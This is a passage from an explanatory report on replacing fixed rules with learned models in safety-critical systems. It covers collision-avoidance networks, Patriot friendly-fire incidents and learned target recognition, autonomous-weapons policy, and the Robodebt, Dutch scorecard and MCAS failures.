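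*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for two versions, one with 122 MB of networks and only 162 kB of table entries, the other with 218 MB and 39 kB. The guarantee is slightly looser than an exact match with the table, because in a box whose corners give different advice, the network may give the advice from any corner. It also covers only the fixed speeds. The engineers argued that these were usually the worst case, but that claim is not part of the proof.

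### Where the networks stand in 2026

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, have since built hybrids of a neural network and a table for two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the full table's entries, and a smaller table supplied the rest. The hybrid was almost a thousand times smaller than the full table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. The researchers checked every entry, so the hybrid is guaranteed to match the full table at its grid points, but between them the guarantee holds only if the software first rounds each situation to a grid point. The complete tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed.

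Newer verification tools can handle larger networks than Reluplex, whose running time grows exponentially with network size. But Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison that found no tool was both complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer, and able to handle large networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used on images.

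No certified collision avoidance system appears to use the neural networks. The FAA's 2024 circular describes ACAS Xa as a precomputed table with additional calculations on board, and lists the version that will add horizontal manoeuvres as still in development. Christensen and colleagues describe certification as a future step. Engineers have shown that some other learned aviation systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, can fit existing approval processes up to a medium level of criticality. Collision avoidance is in a higher category because wrong advice can be catastrophic, and European aviation guidance does not accept statistical testing alone as sufficient evidence.

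### Why engineers could check this replacement

Pagetti (2022), who worked on the hybrid, called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network stands in for something whose right answers are already known.

The number of inputs matters first because it limits how fully a network can be checked. The collision-avoidance grid has seven inputs and 120 million points. Julian and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation for their large network, so one computer could evaluate every point in about 20 hours. Nobody could do the same for the cameras that control Tesla's wipers, because even an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions.

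The complete table matters at least as much, because it let Julian and colleagues measure exactly how often the network's advice differed from it and let the Airbus engineers locate the differences in advance. A hospital has no table that lists, for every combination of vital signs, whether the patient has sepsis. It can compare a model only with the diagnoses of past patients, some of which are wrong.

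Written properties can expose faults in the table as well as in the network, because they don't depend on the table. While Julian and colleagues were working on the compression, it emerged that the ACAS Xu table itself too often announced "clear of conflict" before the threat had passed. A network or hybrid that agreed perfectly with the table would have reproduced that fault whenever the table made it.

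## Weapons fire control: fixed target profiles and learned target recognition

Fire control is the part of a weapon system that selects targets and determines when to fire. Like TCAS, many air-defence weapons compare an approaching object's track with limits set by engineers, but they respond with a missile or gunfire instead of a warning. Some newer weapons recognise targets with learned models. These models are harder to check than the ACAS Xu networks, because no table lists the right answer for every situation. Whether an aircraft is hostile depends on who is flying it, and enemies try to disguise themselves. Governments also keep most of the limits and test results secret.

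### How a fixed target profile works

A target profile is the set of conditions that makes a weapon fire. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the example of a landmine, which might explode under a weight of more than 10 kg. Anyone can predict what will set it off, but a child will do so just as a soldier will. A predictable trigger can therefore be very bad at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

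Older defensive systems use more measurements. Broadly, a radar tracks an object while a computer compares features such as its speed, heading and radar signature with stored limits for each kind of threat. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, lists the Phalanx gun, the US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot missile system among those that have been able to select and engage targets by themselves for decades, under defined conditions.

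In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, says the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons why weapons such as Phalanx have raised fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. The older weapons stay in one place, so the crew knows roughly where they will fire. The crew is beside them and can switch them off if conditions change. And their target profiles are fixed and fairly simple, so the crew is more likely to understand what could trigger an attack.

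Only the last of these reasons concerns the trigger. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, also has a simple target profile, a radar signal. But it searches far from its crew, so its users can foresee what kind of object it will attack but not exactly where or when. If a learned model replaced the fixed profile of a stationary, supervised gun, the crew would still know where the gun could fire but would be less sure what it would fire at.

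### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews defended coalition forces against ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft, on 22 March, was a Royal Air Force Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification request, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

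The RAF's board of inquiry found that the target profile was one of eight contributory factors. The profile's criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer applied the criteria as written, so the error was in the specification.

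The Tornado's transponder also had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a failed power supply. The identification request gave the system a second condition to check before firing, as the safing sensor does in a car's airbag system. Unlike a failed safing sensor, which stops the airbag from firing, the failed transponder removed the Tornado's protection.

The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for aircraft returning to the base. Someone with the procedures and the Patriot criteria could have compared them in advance and might well have found the conflict. The profile was predictable in the sense Kayser and Pletsch value, but predictability helps only if someone works out the predictions. The board noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the Patriot batteries' positions.

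Supervision did not prevent the mistake either. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown. But transponders sometimes fail, and a tighter profile would have made a failure less dangerous.

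On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified it as a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Agreement between two batteries of the same type is weak evidence because whatever misleads one may also mislead the other.

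Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the Tornado incident, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

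The public record is not enough to settle which account is right. Central Command's summary appeared after more than 20 months and did not explain how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. A fixed rule makes an explanation possible, but outsiders get one only if the people who hold the criteria and recordings publish it.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot performed extremely well in 2003 by the usual measures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

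| | Patriot fired | Patriot did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi missiles threatening defended areas | 9 | 0 |
| Coalition sorties | 2 | about 41,000 |

The sensitivity was 100% and the specificity about 99.995%, yet 2 of the 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The specificity is only a rough figure, because many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others may have passed several. The table shows that when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a trigger that almost never fires on a friendly aircraft can still hit one in nearly one engagement out of five.

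The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training to trust its software suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur. It recommended giving operators more control. In a 2003 briefing, the Army also recommended running the systems manually and said that earlier exercises had already shown that Patriot positively identified few aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

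Hawley traces the problem back to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from that system. Nearly everything Safeguard would have tracked in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its logic worked poorly in ambiguous cases. Distribution shift can therefore harm a fixed rule too, even though it was not fitted to data.

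The Army later trained operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for. In another friendly fire incident, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, "a myriad of issues, some systemic" contributed.

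### Learned target recognition

Engineers have worked on automatic target recognition since the 1960s. In the 1980s they introduced template matching, in which a computer searches an image for a stored shape, such as the outline of a fighter jet. Since the 2010s they have increasingly used deep neural networks, which learn from many labelled images. Modern War Institute (2026) compares this to how a small child at first calls every truck a car, then learns finer distinctions from more examples.

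A network of this kind usually produces one number for each category it was trained on, then converts the numbers into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a network trained only on cars, trucks and buses produces the numbers 4, 1 and 0 for an image, the powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the network labels the image "car" with a confidence of 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

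This calculation doesn't check whether the image resembles the training data. If an image of a tractor happens to produce the same three numbers, the network will again report a car with 94% confidence. Designers can add a category for unknown objects or a separate test for unfamiliar images, but both need examples of unfamiliar images or assumptions about what they look like.

The US Air Force saw this kind of failure in a test of an experimental system. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's December 2021 remarks about it. The program performed well under ideal conditions when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in readings that a sensor took at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in a different sensor's readings from almost directly above, and it was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time.

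Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, saying that it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". An operator who took this to mean 90% confidence in each answer would expect about 10 errors in every 100 identifications but get about 75. A rule that required human review below 80% confidence would not have caught these errors. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

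The test is good evidence that a program can be confidently wrong, but it gives little indication of how often this happens. Simpson gave only rough figures and did not say how many trials were run, and the phrase about confidence could also mean that the program was confident in nine cases out of ten. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) repeated the figures, but its source was the same remarks. The number of missiles and the viewing angle changed together, so the account doesn't show which caused the drop.

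Image recognition has also improved a great deal since 2021. More varied training data should reduce such errors, but according to Defense One, pictures of pedestrians from every angle are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones, but these help only as far as they resemble what the sensor will record.

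Enemies also look for ways to evade recognition systems. In one test that Kayser and Pletsch mention, marines evaded a system by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults, which a human guard would probably have noticed.

There is little newer public evidence. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI showed promise in Air Force targeting tests even though it hallucinated, or produced false information. Hallucination is typical of generative models, so these results may have little bearing on the narrower kind of program that Simpson described.

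### What outsiders cannot judge

Armed forces have good reason to keep target profiles secret, because an enemy who knew the limits could stay outside them. Only a short summary of the Defense Science Board report on Patriot is public, and the full report is classified. Outsiders know even less about learned systems. Kayser and Pletsch note that arms makers use "AI" as a marketing term and that it is difficult to verify how sophisticated their software is or which functions it performs by itself. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public information whether any learned recogniser in service makes fewer mistakes than the profile it replaced.

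Armed forces could compare a fixed profile with a learned model without releasing the details. They could run both on the same air traffic, with neither connected to a weapon, set them to catch the same share of test missiles, and count how often each classified a friendly or civilian aircraft as a threat. Ordinary air traffic would supply plenty of harmless aircraft. Real missiles are rare, so measuring how many each system catches would depend mostly on simulations and staged targets, and showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large number of trials.

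### Better discrimination or foreseeable effects

One argument for learned recognition is that fixed profiles are crude. A pressure limit cannot distinguish a child from a soldier, and the Patriot criteria of 2003 could not distinguish a descending Tornado aircraft from a missile. A model that used more of the radar signal, or combined several sensors, might have told them apart. People also misidentify targets. The Defense Science Board reports that in 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it belonged to the enemy.

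*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an American ship that has less than five seconds to respond to the missiles that hit it. The crew has set the ship's defences to wait for an operator's permission, and the ship is lost. Montgomery argues that AI could improve both self-defence and compliance with the law of armed conflict when decisions have to be this fast, but only if people can trust it, which requires them to find its actions predictable, transparent and traceable. This condition is demanding because a learned model puts those properties at risk.

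Fixed rules are at least as fast as neural networks, so the argument about speed supports them too. The RAF board's remedy for the Tornado's misclassification was a tighter rule. As with the smoke detectors, a learned model should have to beat the best rule that someone could write with the same sensors, not just the rule already in use.

The law requires a person who launches an attack to distinguish combatants from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that to do so, the person must be able to "anticipate the effects of an attack". Kayser and Pletsch quote the ICRC's warning that machine learning makes a weapon's functioning opaque, so that someone who reviews or uses it "could not reasonably determine the lawfulness". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC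 urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a learned model can make fewer mistakes on average than a fixed profile while making ones that are harder to predict. Suppose that in 100,000 friendly flights a fixed profile would wrongly engage ten aircraft, all with dead transponders and on one approach route, and a learned model would wrongly engage five, with no pattern that anyone can describe. Commanders who know the profile's weakness can move the route and prevent most of its ten errors, but they have no comparable way to prevent the model's five.

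Knowing in advance what a system will target can therefore save lives as well as meet legal requirements, provided that someone uses that knowledge. In 2003 nobody appears to have compared the Tornado's return procedure with the Patriot criteria, which weakens the practical case for fixed profiles. That oversight does not answer the ICRC's legal point, because the commander could have found out what the profile covered by asking, whereas no one can give a commander a complete account of what a deep network will accept as a target.

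Some critics would accept learned recognition under limits. Hughes, a law researcher at Lancaster University, thinks deep learning could comply with the rules on targeting in some very narrow circumstances, but opposes it in fully autonomous weapons unless developers can make it explainable and able to understand context. Kayser and Pletsch want users to be able to restrict the area, the duration and the types of target, and they want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Restricting a learned weapon to an area known to contain no civilians would limit the harm from a mistake, but it would not make the model easier to understand.

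A common compromise is to have the model propose a target and a person approve it. According to Kayser and Pletsch, most weapons with automatic target recognition work this way, although the maker could easily remove the approval step. The Patriot crews show that this step may add little when people have about a minute to decide and have learned to trust the machine. Hawley considers people very poor at supervising automation and describes an automated weapon with a badly trained crew as, in effect, fully automated. A model that reports 90% confidence when it is mostly wrong would make supervision even harder.

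### Rules in the United States and talks in Geneva

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no agreed definition. The United States said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

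These categories depend on what the operator does, not on how the weapon recognises a target. The American banking guidance, by contrast, treats learned models and simple rules differently. A drone that uses a neural network to follow a tank its operator has picked can count as semi-autonomous, while the Harpy, which uses a simple profile to recognise radars, arguably counts as autonomous.

The boundary is also hard to apply. As an example, Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the recognition software takes over much of the target selection from the operator.

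A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of a plan to "responsibly accelerate" the military use of AI. That period ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The Pentagon is also organising a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn. An internal memo sets near-term deadlines for this work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

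A Senate committee has proposed language on testing such weapons and reporting incidents. ARI wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the design largely determines how much oversight is possible once a weapon is in service. Hawley's experience with Patriot supports ARI's position, since most serious evaluation came just before the formal milestones, when it was too late to change much.

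International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. States began them more than a decade ago under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the United Nations set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. About 100 states favoured one by 2023, according to Kayser and Pletsch. At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, states extended the work of the expert group but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

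## Fixed rules that failed: Robodebt, the Dutch fraud scorecard and Boeing's MCAS

The Patriot criteria that classified a friendly Tornado jet as a missile in 2003 were a fixed rule, and someone could have checked them in advance. Fixed rules have also failed outside warfare, sometimes on a larger scale. In Robodebt, the Australian government used simple division to calculate debts that it had no legal basis to demand from about 433,000 people. Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet of points to pick welfare recipients for extra checks. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

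### Robodebt's division by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began an automated search for people who had declared too little income. It compared people's declarations with the tax office's records of their pay, which often gave only a total for the year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the year's pay by 26 and assigned one share to each fortnight. If the share was larger than the declared income, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who failed to show that the declaration was right received a demand for repayment.

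Suppose a cleaner earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The software averages the year's A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight freely and loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,600 in total, and the department could add a 10% penalty, even though the cleaner owes nothing. The software also understates the cleaner's income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't cancel the error because the cleaner claimed no benefits then.

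If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the pay over those dates and found no debt. But employers only had to report the financial year. The department's letter also asked people to confirm their employer and earnings. Confirming could lead to a debt, but the royal commission that investigated the scheme found that the letter didn't warn people of this. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

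For years, the department had compared the same records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review. Staff then contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, as the scheme became known, the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. A mismatch is reasonable grounds to open a file, but the department now treated it as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

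Many people never replied. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. It has since agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the demands. These totals do not show how many people owed nothing, because some people with unlawful debts did owe money when the department recalculated them properly.

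### Who knew about the averaging

The royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that several people who had access to the method saw the fault early. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way payments were calculated would not change.

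Recipients had much less information, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. The department also left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Even so, the main umbrella body for welfare organisations wrote to the minister in December 2016, three months after the full launch, and correctly described the averaging error. It did not need the software's specification to do this, because the demands were so obviously wrong.

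The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then examined the scheme's business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. The inspection failed partly because the Ombudsman lacked honest information about what the law required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people.

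Tribunal members also set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department that had requested the advice never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised against the method and a second recipient's case reached the Federal Court.

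Robodebt also had execution faults. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, but it had designed the software to use averaging, so the software could have produced the cleaner's false debt even without these faults. The Ombudsman's report listed numerous technical problems but approved the rules.

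### The Dutch fraud scorecard

The Dutch scorecard, or *fraudescorekaart*, was a spreadsheet and a short program that gave benefit recipients points for personal characteristics and added them up. The national employment agency made it available more than two decades ago, and more than a hundred municipalities used it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. A high score often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits.

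The newsroom spent four months obtaining the scorecard through freedom of information laws, then rebuilt its calculations. The indicators included working as a taxi driver, having little education and living in a poor neighbourhood. People also came under suspicion for having once been a builder or hairdresser, according to *Fraudescorekaart Meldpunt*, a report by the Dutch trade union FNV on complaints it collected. Lighthouse Reports found no scientific basis for the indicators or their weights, and no outside validation of the scores. Some indicators, such as "risk neighbourhood", depended on subjective judgement.

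The reconstruction is an interactive page where anyone can audit the scoring by entering a person's details and seeing the score. A user can change only the occupation, for example, and see exactly how many points it is worth.

But the reconstruction cannot show how often the scorecard was right. Lighthouse Reports calls the scores random and prejudiced. The indicators support the charge of prejudice, since a person's neighbourhood is weak grounds for suspicion. Showing that the scores are random would require comparing them with the results of investigations, including investigations of people with low scores, and nobody appears to have done that. Amsterdam released test results for its learned model, Smart Check, so outsiders know more about how well that model performed than about how well this much simpler rule did.

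The scorecard's faults were mostly in its specification. Even if a clerk entered every answer correctly and the spreadsheet added without error, a former hairdresser would still look suspicious. Officials in more than a hundred municipalities could have noticed this by reading the spreadsheet. Internal emails show that officials phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020 because they feared how it would look after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

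Computable reports that even then, five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same scoring inside another program, DPS-Matrix, despite an appeal from the national association of municipalities to stop. They gave it up only after critical press coverage, which began in June 2022. So publishing the rule did help end its use, about twenty years after its introduction.

### MCAS and the single sensor

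The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack, and the wing loses lift if that angle is too steep. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles, and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a limit. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

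The plane has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Code7700, an aviation website, explains that the plane's two flight control computers alternated, and that the active one had access to the other's sensor data but was not allowed to use it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020), whose Democratic majority investigated the crashes, said this violated an FAA requirement.

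The FAA's review of the plane (2020) describes two more design choices that made a false reading dangerous. If the pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switch and then let go, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command also moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. To use invented figures, if each command moved it 2 degrees and the pilot reversed 1.5 degrees each time, it would be 3 degrees out of position after six rounds. Enough repetitions left the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

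On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's replacement sensor, and maintenance staff had not noticed. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. A false reading from a single sensor had activated MCAS in both crashes.

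The bad sensor was an execution fault of a kind that every aircraft sometimes has. It led to disaster because the specification let one sensor move the stabiliser repeatedly and without a limit. An ordinary airbag has a safing sensor to guard against this sort of fault. A separate execution fault affected the crew's warning. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on planes whose airlines had chosen an optional display.

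The MCAS rule was simple, but few people outside Boeing could study it. The flight manual and pilot training left it out, according to The Phnom Penh Post's summary of the Indonesian accident report. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel concluded the FAA didn't know enough about how MCAS worked to assess it properly. The House committee's majority went further and said that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots. Republicans on the committee called the majority's report partisan, but the panel's finding doesn't depend on it.

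Boeing's engineers had the full rule, but their analysis still missed the danger. They relied on FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and the Lion Air crew took longer. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that the assumptions about pilots, combined with the repeated activations, were wrong. An engineer could have predicted each MCAS command from the specification, but predicting the outcome also required knowing what a startled crew would do.

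After the first crash, investigators quickly found the likely cause. Within nine days the FAA had ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. But it left MCAS unchanged while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came four months later. The changes to MCAS were easy to describe. It now compares both sensors, acts once per event and stops before the pilots lose control. Checking the redesigned plane still took the FAA more than 60,000 hours of work.

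### What a readable rule is worth

Robodebt's averaging, the Dutch scorecard and MCAS were all simple enough to explain to a stranger, yet the people they affected had no proper description of them. Supporters of open rules can fairly argue that these cases show the harm secrecy does.

That reply does not fully explain Robodebt, because outside critics described the fault in December 2016 and the government kept using averaging for almost three more years. Another Australian rule, income apportionment, lasted much longer. When officials lacked details of the days a person worked, it divided the person's pay among the benefit fortnights that the pay period overlapped. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had applied it unlawfully from around 2003, and possibly earlier, until the law changed in December 2020. It may have affected up to three million people, according to Victoria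 Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* calls it a "genuine misinterpretation of the law". If so, officials could read the rule for well over a decade without seeing that it was unlawful.

| Rule | Period of use | Earliest known warning or exposure | End of use |
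|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | 2015–2019 | Government lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 |
| Dutch scorecard | About two decades | Journalists, June 2022 | 2020 nationally, later near Utrecht |
| MCAS, original version | 2017–2019 | Crash investigation, November 2018 | March 2019 |
| Income apportionment | At least 2003–2020 | Unclear | December 2020 |

MCAS was in use for the shortest time of the three because two crashes made its failure obvious, and regulators could then ground every plane. A false debt or a needless home visit harms one household at a time, and the authority that caused it usually decides whether to count it as an error.

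These four cases are a biased sample, because a faulty rule that someone corrects within a week does not lead to a royal commission. They show that errors in simple rules can last for years, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that a learned model would have done better. A model trained on Robodebt's debts would have learned to reproduce the false ones, because they would have been its labels.

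Readable rules had a clearer advantage after the failures. Averaging was a distinct step in Robodebt, so the government could identify the debts that depended on it, refund what people had paid and cancel what they still owed. Boeing could change the three faulty parts of MCAS. In Amsterdam, by contrast, nobody has established why Smart Check's bias reversed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider laws under which departments would publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Robodebt's critics had already found the fault without access to the rules, so an auditor could have helped more than publication, provided that it could demand the legal advice as well as the rules and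 compare a sample of debts with people's payslips.

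## Why some substitutions lowered reliability and others did not

Of the ten substitutions below, only two clearly beat a fixed rule in a direct comparison, and one of those comparisons used simulated payments. Tesla's wipers were probably worse than the rain sensors they replaced. The others gave mixed or roughly equal results, beat only an earlier model, or have no published comparison.

| Learned trigger | What it replaced or joined | What the model learned from | Direct measurement lost | Old trigger kept | Measured result |
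|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis score, version 1 | SIRS and similar rules | Patient records, with billing codes as labels | No | Unclear | Slightly more accurate than SIRS, about an hour slower |
| Epic's sepsis score, version 2 | Version 1 | Each hospital's own past patients | No | Only in the background, for the comparison | Better than version 1; not compared with SIRS |
| BiAlert (sepsis) | SIRS and qSOFA | Specialists' judgements of suspected cases | No | Yes, SIRS | Better, in its developers' test |
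| Smart Check (welfare) | Caseworkers' screening | Past investigations | No | No | More investigations, similar hit rate; the city's evaluation was more favourable |
| Project Aurora (money laundering) | Banks' monitoring rules | Simulated launderers | No | Not applicable | Better, in simulation |
| Tesla's wipers | Optical rain sensor | Labelled images and drivers' corrections | Yes | No | Probably worse; no controlled test |
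| Tesla's camera-only driver assistance | Cameras with radar | Video labelled with the help of radar | Yes | No | Emergency braking about the same; false slowing not compared |
| Tesla's airbag prediction | Joined the crash sensors | Unclear | No | Yes | Not independently measured |
| ACAS Xu networks (drones) | Lookup table | The table itself | No | Partly, in the hybrid | About the same in simulation, after a repair |
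| Weapons' target recognition | Fixed target profiles | Labelled images | Unclear | Unclear | Not public |

Several other learned sepsis alerts, including the one in the randomised trial, identified patients better than SIRS did. But most of these substitutions changed the inputs, the labels and the method at once, so we cannot tell from the cases alone how much each change mattered. General research on prediction helps to separate the causes.

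### Inferring what a sensor used to measure

Tesla's wipers and its camera-only cruise control each lost a sensor that measured the relevant quantity directly, so a network has to infer that quantity from images.

A better model can reduce this handicap only up to a point, because the inputs limit what any method can extract. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gathers 104 disease-prediction results from 30 reviews and studies. Typical scores were about 0.78–0.80 for logistic regression, 0.83–0.87 for boosted trees and 0.84–0.88 for neural networks. The gains shrink as the models become more complex, which is consistent with a limit set by the data. The studies covered different diseases and patients, so the pattern is only suggestive.

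The same reasoning would explain why Tesla's most recent fix for the wipers was to measure blade friction, which provides information about the glass that the images lack. The airbag system avoided the problem because Tesla kept the crash sensors.

### Labels that stand in for the real outcome

A model trained to reproduce labels also learns the mistakes in them. Epic's first sepsis score and Smart Check were both trained on labels that were easier to collect than accurate ones. The sepsis score learned to identify patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and Smart Check learned to identify applicants whom officials had considered worth investigating.

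Prison services have the same difficulty when they estimate whether a released prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that some well-known systems use re-arrest as the label. An arrest is not a conviction, and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Catalonia's system, RisCanvi, uses a new prison sentence instead, but because courts are slow, people sometimes return to prison for something they did before their first sentence.

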